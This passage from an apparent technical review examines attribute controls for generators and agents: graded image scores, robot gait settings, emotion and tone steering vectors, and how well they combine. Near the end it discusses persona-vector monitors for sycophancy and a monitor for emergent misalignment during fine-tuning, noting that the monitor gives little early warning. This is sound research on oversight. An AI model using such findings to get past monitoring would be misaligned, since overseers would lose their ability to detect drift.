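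The table compares four methods. The simplest writes the requested score into the prompt. MPGD-flow and UG-flow, adapted from earlier techniques, repeatedly nudge a picture towards the requested score during generation. ScoreDial also nudges the picture, but its generator has been trained beforehand to take the requested score as an input. "Error" is the average distance between the requested score and the guiding scorer's score. "Movement" is how far the second scorer's score rose when the requested score went from 0.1 to 0.9.

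| Method | Error, tyres | Movement, tyres | Error, soap | Movement, soap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 0.267 | −0.014 | 0.260 | 0.027 |
| MPGD-flow | 0.003 | −0.021 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| UG-flow | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.182 | 0.312 |
| ScoreDial | 0.013 | 0.285 | 0.007 | 0.452 |

On tyres, MPGD-flow had the smallest error, but the second scorer's score did not rise. The nudges probably changed details that affect the first scorer but that a viewer would hardly notice. When Tang and colleagues removed the requested level from ScoreDial's inputs and kept only the nudging, the error stayed at 0.015 or below for all four qualities, but the movement fell by more than half.

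People's judgments agreed with the second scorer. The comparison covered only tyres and soap, with 15 raters for each. Raters saw pairs of rows, each row containing five pictures made for increasing requested levels of a quality, and chose the row in which the quality increased more clearly. They chose ScoreDial's row over MPGD-flow's in 95% of judgments for tyres and 97% for soap.

AlignDiff is probably less exposed to this problem than MPGD-flow. Its planner learns the targets in advance, and at run time the attribute model only chooses among finished plans instead of reshaping them. But its model-scored results can't rule the problem out.

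### Sorting three videos

Dong and colleagues had people evaluate AlignDiff's output. They set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, made a five-second video at each setting, and asked evaluators to sort the shuffled videos from lowest to highest level. 424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires covering AlignDiff and the three comparison methods. The table shows how accurately evaluators sorted AlignDiff's videos, alongside AlignDiff's results from the attribute model, where a larger area means closer matching.

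| Robot | Area, scripted labels | Area, human labels | Sorting, scripted labels | Sorting, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.628 | 0.485 | 85% | 95% |
| Walker | 0.621 | 0.597 | 70% | 94% |
| Humanoid | 0.327 | 0.313 | 66% | 66% |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.465 | 74% | 85% |

AlignDiff did far better than the alternatives, none of which averaged more than 39%. Some of their scores are strangely low. Three videos can be put in six orders, so a random guess would be entirely right about 17% of the time, but behaviour cloning scored 0% on the hopper with human labels and the Decision Transformer scored 3% on the walker.

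Dong and colleagues don't give a formula for accuracy, but the questionnaire suggests an explanation. Evaluators could answer "None" for any or all of the three videos if they found the level hard to judge. If these answers count as wrong, a method whose three videos look alike will score close to zero. A method that reversed the scale would also score zero, so a low score alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

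On average, AlignDiff gets higher scores from the attribute models when it is trained on scripted labels, but the evaluators sorted its videos better when it had learned from human labels. Each version's area is measured with a different attribute model, trained on that version's own labels. Scripts calculate speed and height without noise, which makes their labels easier to learn and match. A larger area therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can see the settings more clearly.

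Dong and colleagues conclude that human labels reflect an intuition that scripted labels don't, but their other results don't support this as a general rule. With human labels, average sorting accuracy fell for the Decision Transformer and for offline reinforcement learning, and hardly changed for behaviour cloning. AlignDiff's accuracy on the humanoid did not improve. The mix of attributes may also matter, since some are easier to see than others. The paper gives separate results only for humanness, which has no scripted labels for comparison. On that attribute, evaluators sorted AlignDiff's videos with 93% accuracy for the walker and 73% for the humanoid.

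The test was also fairly easy. The settings were far apart, and the questionnaire named the attribute and told people what to look for, such as how many squares of the floor grid a step crosses. A user watching a robot at home doesn't get that guidance, and may want a change as small as 0.5 to 0.6.

### The right order and the right amount

Sorting tests whether people see more of the attribute at higher settings, but not whether the amount they see matches the setting. If settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 looked like 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, attentive viewers could still sort every set correctly, even though the perceived change would be an eighth of the requested change.

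People can agree with the order of behaviors on AlignDiff's humanness scale and still expect something different at a given setting. At 0.9 the humanoid walks on two legs. At 0.5 it moves on one leg, which Dong and colleagues compare to a person with an injured right leg, and at 0.1 it collapses and convulses. Most people would put these three in the right order, but a user who asked for medium humanness might expect a slightly mechanical walk rather than movement on one leg.

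The attribute model can't prevent this, because 0.5 only means halfway between the scores of the weakest and strongest clips, whatever the robot does at that setting. To test whether people perceive the intended amount, researchers would need to give them visible reference points. For example, they could show viewers the clips at 0 and 1 and ask where a third clip falls between them.

### Steering the emotion of a text

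The most detailed human data on graded settings concern text. Diallo and colleagues steered texts towards one of six emotions by adding a vector to the model's activations, then asked 190 people to rate them. They used eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 and 19 prompts, such as describing a family's day in the 1980s. Each participant read the 48 texts for one prompt in random order and rated every text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. The researchers collected over 7,000 ratings. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion, and the last row shows how comprehensible people found the texts steered towards disgust.

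| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
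| Comprehensibility (disgust) | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for these five emotions. Ratings of surprise fell only slightly, from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at full strength. An automatic emotion classifier also detected little change in surprise, so the vector probably failed to make the texts more surprising.

Perceived emotion rose unevenly with strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.05 increased perceived disgust by 0.03 points, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 increased it by 1.33. At a few steps the rating fell, as it did for anger, from 1.97 to 1.63. These average ratings could replace a model judge's scores in a response curve like the one in Persona Dosing. A user who wanted disgust at 4 out of 7 would then get a strength of about 0.23.

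Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths of around 0.15, where the texts were almost as comprehensible as without steering. At that strength, disgust, fear and joy each rose by about 1.2 or 1.3 points, and anger by 0.7. Most of the larger changes also made the texts less comprehensible. Between strengths of 0.25 and 0.35, disgust rose by only 0.3 points while comprehensibility fell by 1.9.

The average ratings are a better guide to what readers perceived than the study's headline figures, which are partial eta squared values of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The headline values can easily mislead because they measure the effect of which emotion the researchers steered towards, not how strongly they steered. The values for steering strength are only 0.291 for disgust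 and 0.113 for fear. These lower values also understate the effect of strength, because they average over texts steered towards all six emotions, and a stronger push towards joy should not make a text more disgusting.

Readers also perceived emotions that nobody had requested. At a strength of 0.25, texts steered towards anger scored 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust. Another text steered towards anger, at a strength of 0.2, describes children who are "forced to wear the same clothes every day" and a mother who does all the housework by hand because she can't afford a washing machine. The vector changed the family's circumstances as well as the tone, and a reader could reasonably find the text sad or disgusting instead of angry.

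### How well automatic scores follow people

Diallo and colleagues compared readers' average ratings with the classifier's scores across the eight strengths. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but lower for joy (0.81), anger (0.76) and surprise (0.16). The mean was 0.78. So for most emotions, a developer who only wants to know whether more steering gives more emotion could use the classifier instead of readers.

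Each correlation compares eight averages, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would rate a single text as a reader does. The classifier's scores also differ in level from readers' ratings. At full steering strength, the classifier's scores for disgust and fear were close to their maximum of 1, while readers' averages stayed below 5 out of 7. Without steering, the classifier's joy score was very low, though readers' average joy rating was already 2.57. Steering towards anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A developer who calibrated an anger control on that classifier would conclude that the control hardly worked.

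Other comparisons found that automatic scores exaggerate differences. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), raters compared pairs of texts written with different steering methods or at different intensities. Their choices broadly matched those of the model judge GPT-4o, but the margins between methods were smaller. The raters were the paper's authors, who had expectations about the results. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model both rated sentences with "only" higher than sentences with "even". The gap was 2.20 points for people and 3.58 for the model, which gave every "only" sentence the top rating.

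If a control is calibrated with a model judge whose scores spread out more than people's do, a setting that raises the judge's score by 40 points may look like a much smaller change to a reader. Small differences in automatic scores, such as the rise of 0.04 across SteerLM's toxicity settings, need even more caution because readers may not notice them.

### Does a request for 0.7 look like 0.7?

ScoreDial comes closest to a direct test of requested levels against perceived ones. In a study separate from the comparison of rows, Tang and colleagues had 15 raters for each of two qualities score 40 of its pictures, made with requests of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The raters scored the pictures one at a time without knowing the requests. They used the rating scales from the original data, which had five points for slip resistance and seven for translucency. Eight pictures appeared twice to check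 that the raters were consistent.

The rank correlation between the requested level and people's average rating was 0.83 for tyres and 0.86 for soap. With scores from the scorer that guided generation in place of people's ratings, it was 0.98 for both, the highest possible value with only five requested levels. People therefore saw the requested order, but less reliably than the scorer's results suggest.

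These correlations show little about how much of an attribute people perceive at a given setting. Tang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the average ratings, and it accounted for 67% of their variation for tyres and 79% for soap. But a good fit doesn't require any particular slope. If all the ratings moved halfway towards the middle of the scale, neither the rank correlation nor the fit would change, although a request for 0.9 would look much more moderate.

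The second scorer's results hint that something like this may happen. When the request rose by 0.8, its scores rose by 0.29 for tyres and 0.45 for soap. Tang and colleagues rightly don't treat these scores as calibrated, because a scorer fitted to so few images tends to make predictions close to the average.

Some of ScoreDial's success may not carry over to agents. It measures and corrects a picture many times before anyone sees it, which takes about 30 seconds, but a robot can't undo a step after putting its foot down too hard. AlignDiff can score a plan before carrying it out, but the robot may not follow the plan exactly. ScoreDial's pictures were also very uniform, such as treads seen from above or single bars of soap. An agent moves through changing surroundings, and a walk that is soft on carpet may be loud on tiles.

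A more basic difference is that raters judged only how slip-resistant the tyres looked. That suits a designer who cares about customers' impressions, but the owner of the night-time robot cares about what people in bed can hear, and a walk that looks soft can still be noisy.

### How much is "slightly"?

Users who type words instead of numbers face the same problem. Tabach reviews older research with people, which found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" change the perceived intensity of an adjective by fairly stable factors. People also tend to agree on the order of vague expressions even when they attach different numbers to them.

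Language models often get the order right too, but the size of their steps can be far off. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) asked two open models to change a colour "a little", "somewhat" or "much" in a given direction, and measured the steps in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. When Qwen3-14B made colours redder, its typical steps were 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units. If a colour needs to be 24 units redder, a typical "much" step overshoots by about 52 units. The model moves in the right direction and takes a bigger step for a stronger word, but the colour ends up further from the target than it started.

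Loyola and colleagues reduced such errors by adapting the words to the model. They measured its typical step for each phrase on 32 colours, then chose the phrase whose step was closest to the change they needed. On 128 new starting colours, this cut the average error from 12.4 to 6.9 units for Qwen and from 11.1 to 5.9 for Gemma 4 12B, relative to a fixed rule for choosing the phrase. Under the fixed rule, adding "a little", "somewhat" or "much" gave results no better for Qwen, and worse for Gemma, than asking for "redder" alone. Nearly all of the gain came from large corrections, where their method often replaced "much" with "somewhat". People did not judge any of the colours, so the study did not test whether the results would look right.

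The effect of a word also depends on the starting point. In Tabach's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, when the current share of time for innovation was 0% or 5%, strong words such as "drastically" led to settings about 40 percentage points higher than weak words such as "slightly". From 50%, the difference was 5 points. From 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs, and several fairly strong words never led to a change. People may also mean less by "significantly more" when little room is left, but Tabach has not yet compared the model's choices with theirs.

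### Readers differ

These human results are averages, and individual users may perceive something different. In the study of emotional texts, average disgust at strength 0.20 was 3.21 out of 7, but the standard deviation was 2.76, so many readers must have found almost no disgust and many others a great deal. Some of this spread comes from the different prompts. To separate that from differences between readers, Diallo and colleagues measured how much readers of the same texts agreed, using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings depend on the text and close to 0 when they depend mostly on the reader.

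Reliability for a single reader was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that steering affected, and 0.05 for surprise. For the average of ten readers, it was between 0.71 and 0.87 for those five. The study's abstract reports only the ten-reader range and calls reliability high. That is fair for a developer who wants to know how a text comes across to readers in general. But the lower range applies to a single user who sets disgust to 4, because they are the only reader. The participants were also more alike than most users would be, since all spoke English as their first language and had passed a test of recognising emotions in text.

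Dong and colleagues found no significant difference in sorting accuracy by evaluators' gender or experience with AI. But two groups can have the same average accuracy even if people within each group disagree. Sorting also doesn't measure differences in degree, because two people can agree on which of three walks is the most human while only one of them finds it convincing.

A control can avoid much of this by letting each user judge the amount. In Guan and colleagues' binary search, the user watches a behaviour and asks for more or less until it looks right. The underlying number doesn't have to match anyone's perception, as long as a higher setting looks like more to that user. The sorting test suggests that AlignDiff's settings usually meet this condition when they are far apart. But the last few steps of the search are much smaller, and Guan and colleagues tested it only with simulated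 users, who can detect any difference.

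## Do the controls work in combinations never seen in training?

AlignDiff's simulated walker has five attributes, which at ten levels each would allow 100,000 combinations. The walker's recordings contain 3.2 million time steps, or 100,000 separate examples of 32 steps, so a perfectly even spread would provide only one example per combination. The real spread is far from even because the recordings come from just 32 policies. SteerLM's seven attributes at ten levels each allow ten million combinations.

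A control is therefore useful only if the model can learn what each attribute does and combine those effects. This could take much less data than covering every combination of all five attributes. Five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of levels, so 1,000 cases would show how any two levels of different attributes combine.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar request

An unfamiliar request can differ from the training data in four ways:

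- It asks for a level between trained levels. The recordings contain walks at speeds of 0.4 and 0.6, and the user wants 0.5.
- It asks for a new combination of trained levels. The recordings contain fast upright walks and slow crouching ones, and the user wants a fast crouching walk.
- It asks for a level beyond the trained range, such as a walk faster than any in the recordings.
- It asks for a combination that no behaviour can satisfy.

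Impossible combinations are not always obvious. Suppose someone wants a text at a fifth-grade reading level whose words average three syllables. Even if every sentence is a single word, the Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a grade level of 0.39 × 1 + 11.8 × 3 − 15.59 = 20.2.

When an agent misses a target, such as Guan and colleagues' softer walk with very long steps, we can't tell from the miss alone whether the combination was impossible or just new to the agent. Better training may help with new combinations, but only changing the request helps with impossible ones.

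### What AlignDiff's walker could do

Dong and colleagues checked whether AlignDiff can produce behaviour that is missing from its training recordings. For the walker's speed and torso height, they plotted the measured values in the recordings at each attribute score, then the values AlignDiff produced when given that score as a target. The plots of the recordings have gaps, which Dong and colleagues call "disconnected regions", and AlignDiff's walks filled them in. The simulator measures speed and height directly, so this result doesn't rely on the attribute model to judge AlignDiff's output.

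The plots show each attribute separately, so they are evidence about levels between the trained ones. The evidence on new combinations is less direct. Dong and colleagues drew the targets in their main test at random, so many of the combinations were probably new, but they did not report results for new and familiar combinations separately. In a shorter test, the walker followed a request for speed 0.75 and torso height 0.4, then one for speed 0.875 and height 0.7, but either pair may have been in the recordings.

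Dong and colleagues also tried the walker on two tasks it had never trained on, crossing gaps and avoiding obstacles. Its recordings contained only locomotion. A person judged what the situation required and adjusted the walker's speed, torso height and stride as it moved. The walker kept its balance through this unfamiliar sequence of settings and completed both tasks. They show selected moments from these runs but give no success rate, so the test shows that the tasks are possible with such a control, but not how reliably people can do them.

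### Dialogue with held-out combinations

For text, *Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested new combinations in dialogue by leaving them out of the training data. Each reply in one of its datasets has an emotion, such as surprise, and an act, such as informing. Models were trained on 18 combinations and tested on six others made from the same emotions and acts. CTRL, the method that puts a code in front of the text, was 3.93 percentage points less accurate on emotion and 9.65 points less accurate on act for unseen combinations than for seen ones.

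Their own model, DCG, lost only 0.41 and 0.11 points. It passes the words for all attributes through one shared network, which turns them into a prompt, so it doesn't need a separately learned prompt for each value. It also has an extra training penalty:

−ln [ P(r | d, c) / (P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′)) ].

Here r is the recorded reply, d is the dialogue so far, c is the reply's true combination of attributes, and each c′ is a wrong combination. A model that ignores the attributes gives the reply the same probability under every combination, so with two wrong combinations the fraction is one third and the penalty is 1.10. If the reply is a quarter as likely under each wrong combination as under the true one, the fraction rises to two thirds and the penalty falls to 0.41. The model therefore has to use the attributes, which SteerLM's training does not ensure. Without this penalty, DCG's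 accuracy on emotion in unseen combinations fell from 70.7% to 60.4%.

DCG expressed the requested act in only 39% of replies with unseen combinations and in hardly more with seen ones, so a small drop from seen to unseen combinations does not mean that control is good.

### A harder test for text

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, suspected that such tests were too easy. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews with two to four attributes each, such as sentiment, topic and tense. The collections have between 8 and 40 combinations of attribute values. Zhong and colleagues withheld combinations in three ways:

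- one combination at a time, averaging over every choice
- half of the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from those in testing
- as many as possible, while every single attribute value still appears in training

They trained classifiers to check each attribute and averaged the accuracy over attributes, so a text with the right sentiment but the wrong tense counts as half right. The table gives accuracy on seen combinations first, then on unseen ones.

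| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Most withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| DCG | 79.7% → 76.7% | 78.4% → 67.7% | 78.9% → 59.3% |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

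CTRL, DCG and Contrastive Prefix learn from texts labelled with several attributes at once. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points when one combination was missing from training and by 12 to 22 when most were. DCG lost nearly 20 points with most combinations missing, although it had lost almost nothing in its own test. Distribution-Lens learns each attribute separately and looks for text that satisfies all of them. It scored highest on seen combinations but lost at least 29 points on unseen ones, even when only one was missing. Some attributes have just two values, so an accuracy near 50% can be close to guessing.

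The results depend heavily on which combinations are withheld from training. On one dataset, CTRL and DCG showed almost no drop when Zhong and colleagues withheld a random half of the combinations. With several attributes, the remaining half usually still contains most of the pairs, so a model has trained on positive sentiment with the past tense even if it has not trained on both together with a particular topic.

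Zhong and colleagues think that models handle an unseen combination like the most similar one from training. For example, a model trained on positive texts about sport only in the past tense may still use the past tense when asked for such a text in the present. Their method, Meta-MCTG, trains the model to recombine attribute values. It takes a trial step on one batch of texts, checks the result on a second batch that contains the same values in other combinations, and adjusts the model to do well on both. This improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but by at most 3.64 points. The method can't be used when most combinations are missing from the training data, because there is then nothing to recombine.

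These trained models are small by current standards, and large models have seen far more combinations in pretraining, but size has not removed the problem altogether. Chang and colleagues trained a small Llama to change one attribute at a time. It could also change two, but its side effects were about twice as large.

### More combinations, and exact values

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on part of a complete grid of combinations, with every value appearing at least once. Success on new combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in training than on the number of images. If this holds for robots, a developer with a fixed budget should record many gaits briefly instead of a few gaits at length.

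The form of the request also matters. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a diffusion model produced unseen combinations correctly in 98.4% of cases when given the exact value of every attribute, 65.6% when given full descriptions in words, and 47.3% when given incomplete descriptions. A word such as "large" covers many sizes, so the model learns from only approximate information about the attribute. These results favour numerical targets, but a second kind of image generator, trained to predict discrete codes, was correct in only about 39% of cases with either exact values or full descriptions.

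### Why two steering vectors interfere

Developers usually derive a steering vector for each attribute separately, so any combination of vectors is new to them. The obvious way to combine two attributes is to add both vectors to the activations:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂.

Adding vectors together works as intended only if they are perpendicular. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between vectors for five conversational tones in a small Llama model. At one layer, the cosine between "concise" and "expert" was −0.45, so they partly oppose each other. If both vectors have length 1 and the program adds each at strength 1, the activation moves only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 in each direction. "Casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46, so at the same strength each gets a push of 1.46 instead of the intended 1.

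Raising the strengths can compensate, but it moves the activation farther, and larger movements tend to do more damage to the text. To get a full push in both the concise and expert directions, each strength must rise to 1/0.55, or 1.82. The activation then moves a total distance of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. Vectors also differ in length, so without correction the longest one dominates.

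In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to make plain addition work by inserting each vector at the layer that suits it best. They combined vectors for output language and conciseness in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The results varied widely between languages and were generally worse than asking the model for a brief answer in the target language. Combinations tended to work better when the vectors were closer to perpendicular.

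Responses that Kang and colleagues list as successful can still be poor answers. One was meant to explain vaccination and herd immunity, but it consists of ten words of ungrammatical German and does not mention herd immunity.

### A shared classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace the separate vectors with one small neural network that recognises all the attributes in the activations. When a user requests several tones, their method, K-Steering, calculates how to change the activations so that the network's scores for those tones rise:

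a′ = a − α∇L(a).

L is the average score of any tones to avoid, minus the average score of the requested tones. The gradient ∇L depends on the current activation, so the push can change direction from one word to the next, unlike the push from a fixed vector.

Oozeer and colleagues steered three models toward one to three tones or debating styles at a time. In every setting, the models expressed these more strongly with K-Steering than with averaged steering vectors. However, they measured this with another classifier of the same design as K-Steering's own, applied to the model's final layer instead of its text. To check the measure, they took the 15 combinations where the two methods' classifier scores differed most and had a language model compare the answers. Its verdict matched the classifier's in 10 cases, when guessing would match in seven or eight.

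### Rotation in a shared subspace

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates the activation instead of adding to it. It takes two directions for each attribute and combines them all into one subspace, a small part of the activation space that contains everything relevant to the requested tones. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Within the subspace, it gives more weight to the tones that the current activation opposes most strongly, then rotates the activation towards the weighted combination without changing the activation's length.

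Suppose two tone directions are perpendicular and an activation's part in the subspace is (−3, −4). That part points away from both tones, with strengths of 3 and 4, so the target direction is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Rotation keeps the part's length at 5, so the result is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If the activation already pointed towards both tones, the program would leave it unchanged.

Rotation avoids the growth in length that comes from adding vectors, and it needs no training for a new set of tones. An optional extra push strengthens the effect. Although the directions had never been combined before, Ghasemi and colleagues tuned this push, and the strengths of the other methods, for every combination.

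They evaluated ORBIT on ToneBank, a set of questions from Oozeer and colleagues that can be answered in an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise tone. A model judge scored each requested tone from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gain over the unsteered model across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
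| Added vectors | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| K-Steering | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

All three methods lose most of their effect once three tones are requested together. ORBIT's lead also nearly disappears, and added vectors scored slightly higher on two of the three models. ORBIT did spread its gains more evenly across the tones. On a measure that is positive only when every requested tone improves, it stayed above zero on all three models, though it scored only 0.02 on one. Added vectors fell below zero on all three.

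Unsteered scores rose from about 3.9 for single tones to 5.2 for three, which complicates the comparison. Each tone appears equally often among the singles and the triples, so the judge probably scores more leniently when rating several tones. The higher starting score leaves a little less room for improvement, but the difference is too small to explain why the gain from steering fell from 2.5 points to 0.5.

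K-Steering failed here, although it succeeded in the original study by Oozeer and colleagues. They trained its classifier for 30 passes over the data, while Ghasemi and colleagues used 5 passes and a network half as wide. The difference in results may therefore come partly from a weaker version of the method and partly from scoring text instead of activations.

### Gates that learn to work together

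*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary steering vectors but adds a gate, a small learned function that sets each vector's strength from the current activation, much as Heyman and Vandeputte's method does. If the text is already formal, the gate can reduce or reverse the push towards formality. When a gate is trained alone, no other vector has changed the activations it receives, so Gurgurov and colleagues also train the gates for a combination together, with both vectors active.

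The evaluation combined nine output languages with 14 behaviours on nine models. The score is the harmonic mean of the measures for language, behaviour and relevance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The behaviours include formality and humour but also attributes unrelated to style, so averages across them are only a rough guide to control of tone.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
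| Second gate trained to fit the first | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Vectors added at constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The gates behind the best result had trained on each combination, so that result does not test unseen ones. Separately trained gates were tested on new combinations, but they scored 17.7 points lower and did worse than prompting, which needs no preparation for a new combination. ORBIT's low average comes mostly from switching languages. It scored 77.9 when the output language was English, ahead of both prompting and added vectors, but 22.4 when it was Arabic.

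Joint training changed how the gates interact. On one Llama model, the two gates in a combination pushed with the same sign 71% of the time before joint training and only 39% afterwards. One gate had apparently learned to oppose the other. This is hard to learn from single attributes, which may explain why the separately trained gates fell short.

Adding an attribute also reduced the models' general knowledge. On two Llama models, accuracy on four standard tests was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with one gate and 63.9% with two gates trained together. Two vectors at constant strength cut it to 41.6%. A drawback of gates is that they set the steering strength automatically, so the user can no longer choose it.

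### Learning the word "and"

Another approach is to learn a general way to combine attributes instead of learning each combination. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains a special input token for each behaviour, which acts like a compressed instruction. It then freezes these tokens and trains one more that means "and". The model could use the "and" token with behaviours and combinations that were absent from that token's training. For larger models, training it only on pairs was enough.

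The tokens controlled combinations better than written instructions did, and using both worked better still. The experiment tested only behaviours that a program could check, so it doesn't show whether the same token can combine warmth and formality. But the approach deals with the number of combinations more directly than joint gates, which need new training for each one.

### When one attribute drowns out another

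Another problem arises when attributes need different amounts of steering. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered sentiment, topic and style in diffusion language models, which start from a masked or scrambled text and refine all its words over many steps. Features for topic separated the two classes of text two to three times as strongly as features for sentiment. When both are steered with equal strength, topic therefore reaches its limit before sentiment reaches its target.

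Their correction measures how much strength each attribute needs by itself and reduces the strength for those that need less. If topic needs a strength of 4 and sentiment 10, topic gets 0.4 times the shared setting. They also time the steering to when each attribute emerges. In one model, half of the topic emerges within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment takes 23%, so steering topic throughout mostly disturbs other things. In that model, constant steering shifted unrequested attributes by up to 57 percentage points, and timed steering by up to 33.

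Even with timing, control usually weakened when attributes were combined. The classifiers' average confidence that the requested attributes were present fell from 89% for one attribute to 78% for two or three in this model, and from 85% to 77% in another. In a third model, confidence fell only from 99% to 96%, but the text became hard to read. A model judge rated its fluency at 1.3 out of 5, versus 3.8 without steering.

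### Which cases the evidence covers

Most of this evidence concerns new combinations of trained values, mainly categories, such as past or present tense, or whether a tone is present at all. Hardly any of it comes from deliberately removing a combination of numeric levels from training, such as softness 0.8 with step size 0.3, and then requesting it. The clearest evidence for levels between those seen in training is AlignDiff's results for speed and torso height, which cover one simulated body.

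There is much less evidence that the controls work for requests beyond the trained range. AlignDiff rules out such requests by limiting every target to between 0 and 1. Guan and colleagues' methods reached many targets that were absent from their training clips but failed more often near the ends of the scale. The robots that carried wine glasses and sorted cans exceeded their first demonstrations, but only after several rounds of retraining on their own attempts.

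None of these studies was designed to test impossible combinations, though some may have included them by accident. In ToneBank, the expert tone calls for advanced terminology and the casual tone calls for simple language. When Ghasemi and colleagues requested all five tones at once from the larger Llama model, ORBIT scored 4.9 out of 10, ahead of the other methods. They describe the opposing tones in their tests as compatible, but they didn't ask people to write such answers, so nobody knows what a skilled writer would score.

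A good control would warn users about such requests. Persona Dosing can do this for a single trait, because its developers measured the response at 13 strengths and can see which scores never occur. Measuring five traits together at the same 13 strengths would take 13⁵, or 371,293, settings. Developers would have to estimate the limits from far fewer measurements, and those estimates would also have to hold for untested combinations.

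## Do attribute controls help people oversee a running agent?

Someone overseeing a running agent has to notice problems, correct them in time and check that the corrections worked. For example, the owner of the night-time robot might set softness to 0.8 and still be woken by heavy footsteps. Someone then has to change the walk before it wakes everyone else, and check that the new walk is quieter. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), divides the work further into defining what to monitor, observing it, detecting a problem, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. An attribute model can do the observing, and changing an attribute target is one way to respond. A person still has to decide which readings count as a problem, and the control doesn't help to find the cause.

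### Noticing a problem

An attribute model can score a robot's movement while the robot is running, so the owner could see the measured softness next to the requested softness. The score lags behind the behaviour because it covers a stretch of movement. If it covers the last three seconds and the robot starts to stamp, then one second later two thirds of the scored movement is still the quiet walk. A score over a shorter stretch would react sooner, but the shorter stretch might not show the attribute clearly.

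For language models, a program can read the gauge from the activations. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. As *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes the method, a program projects the activations onto such a direction while the model is writing. If the direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the activation is h = (2, 1), the reading is

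h · v = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

If the activation later moves to (3, 2), the reading rises to 3.6.

To judge whether a rise from 2.2 to 3.6 is a reason to step in, people need to know how much the reading varies when nothing is wrong and how the model behaves at each level. This information is mostly missing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the work on persona vectors and similar gauges includes neither a test on cases without drift nor measurements of behaviour at increasing doses.

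A monitor would be especially valuable if it detected changes in a model before the model's behaviour changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for models in training. For each side of a trait, it combines five instructions with 30 questions and reads the activations just before the model starts to answer. The average difference between the two sides gives the trait's direction, and the monitor tracks the model's position along it during fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that this monitor separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even on three kinds of data not used to build it. But it detected the drift at about the point in training when the answers became measurably worse. It could save people from reading thousands of answers, but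 it gives little advance warning.

### Changing the behaviour in mid-run

Dong and colleagues tested how well AlignDiff's simulated walker follows changes to its targets while moving. They set new targets every 200 steps in an 800-step run.

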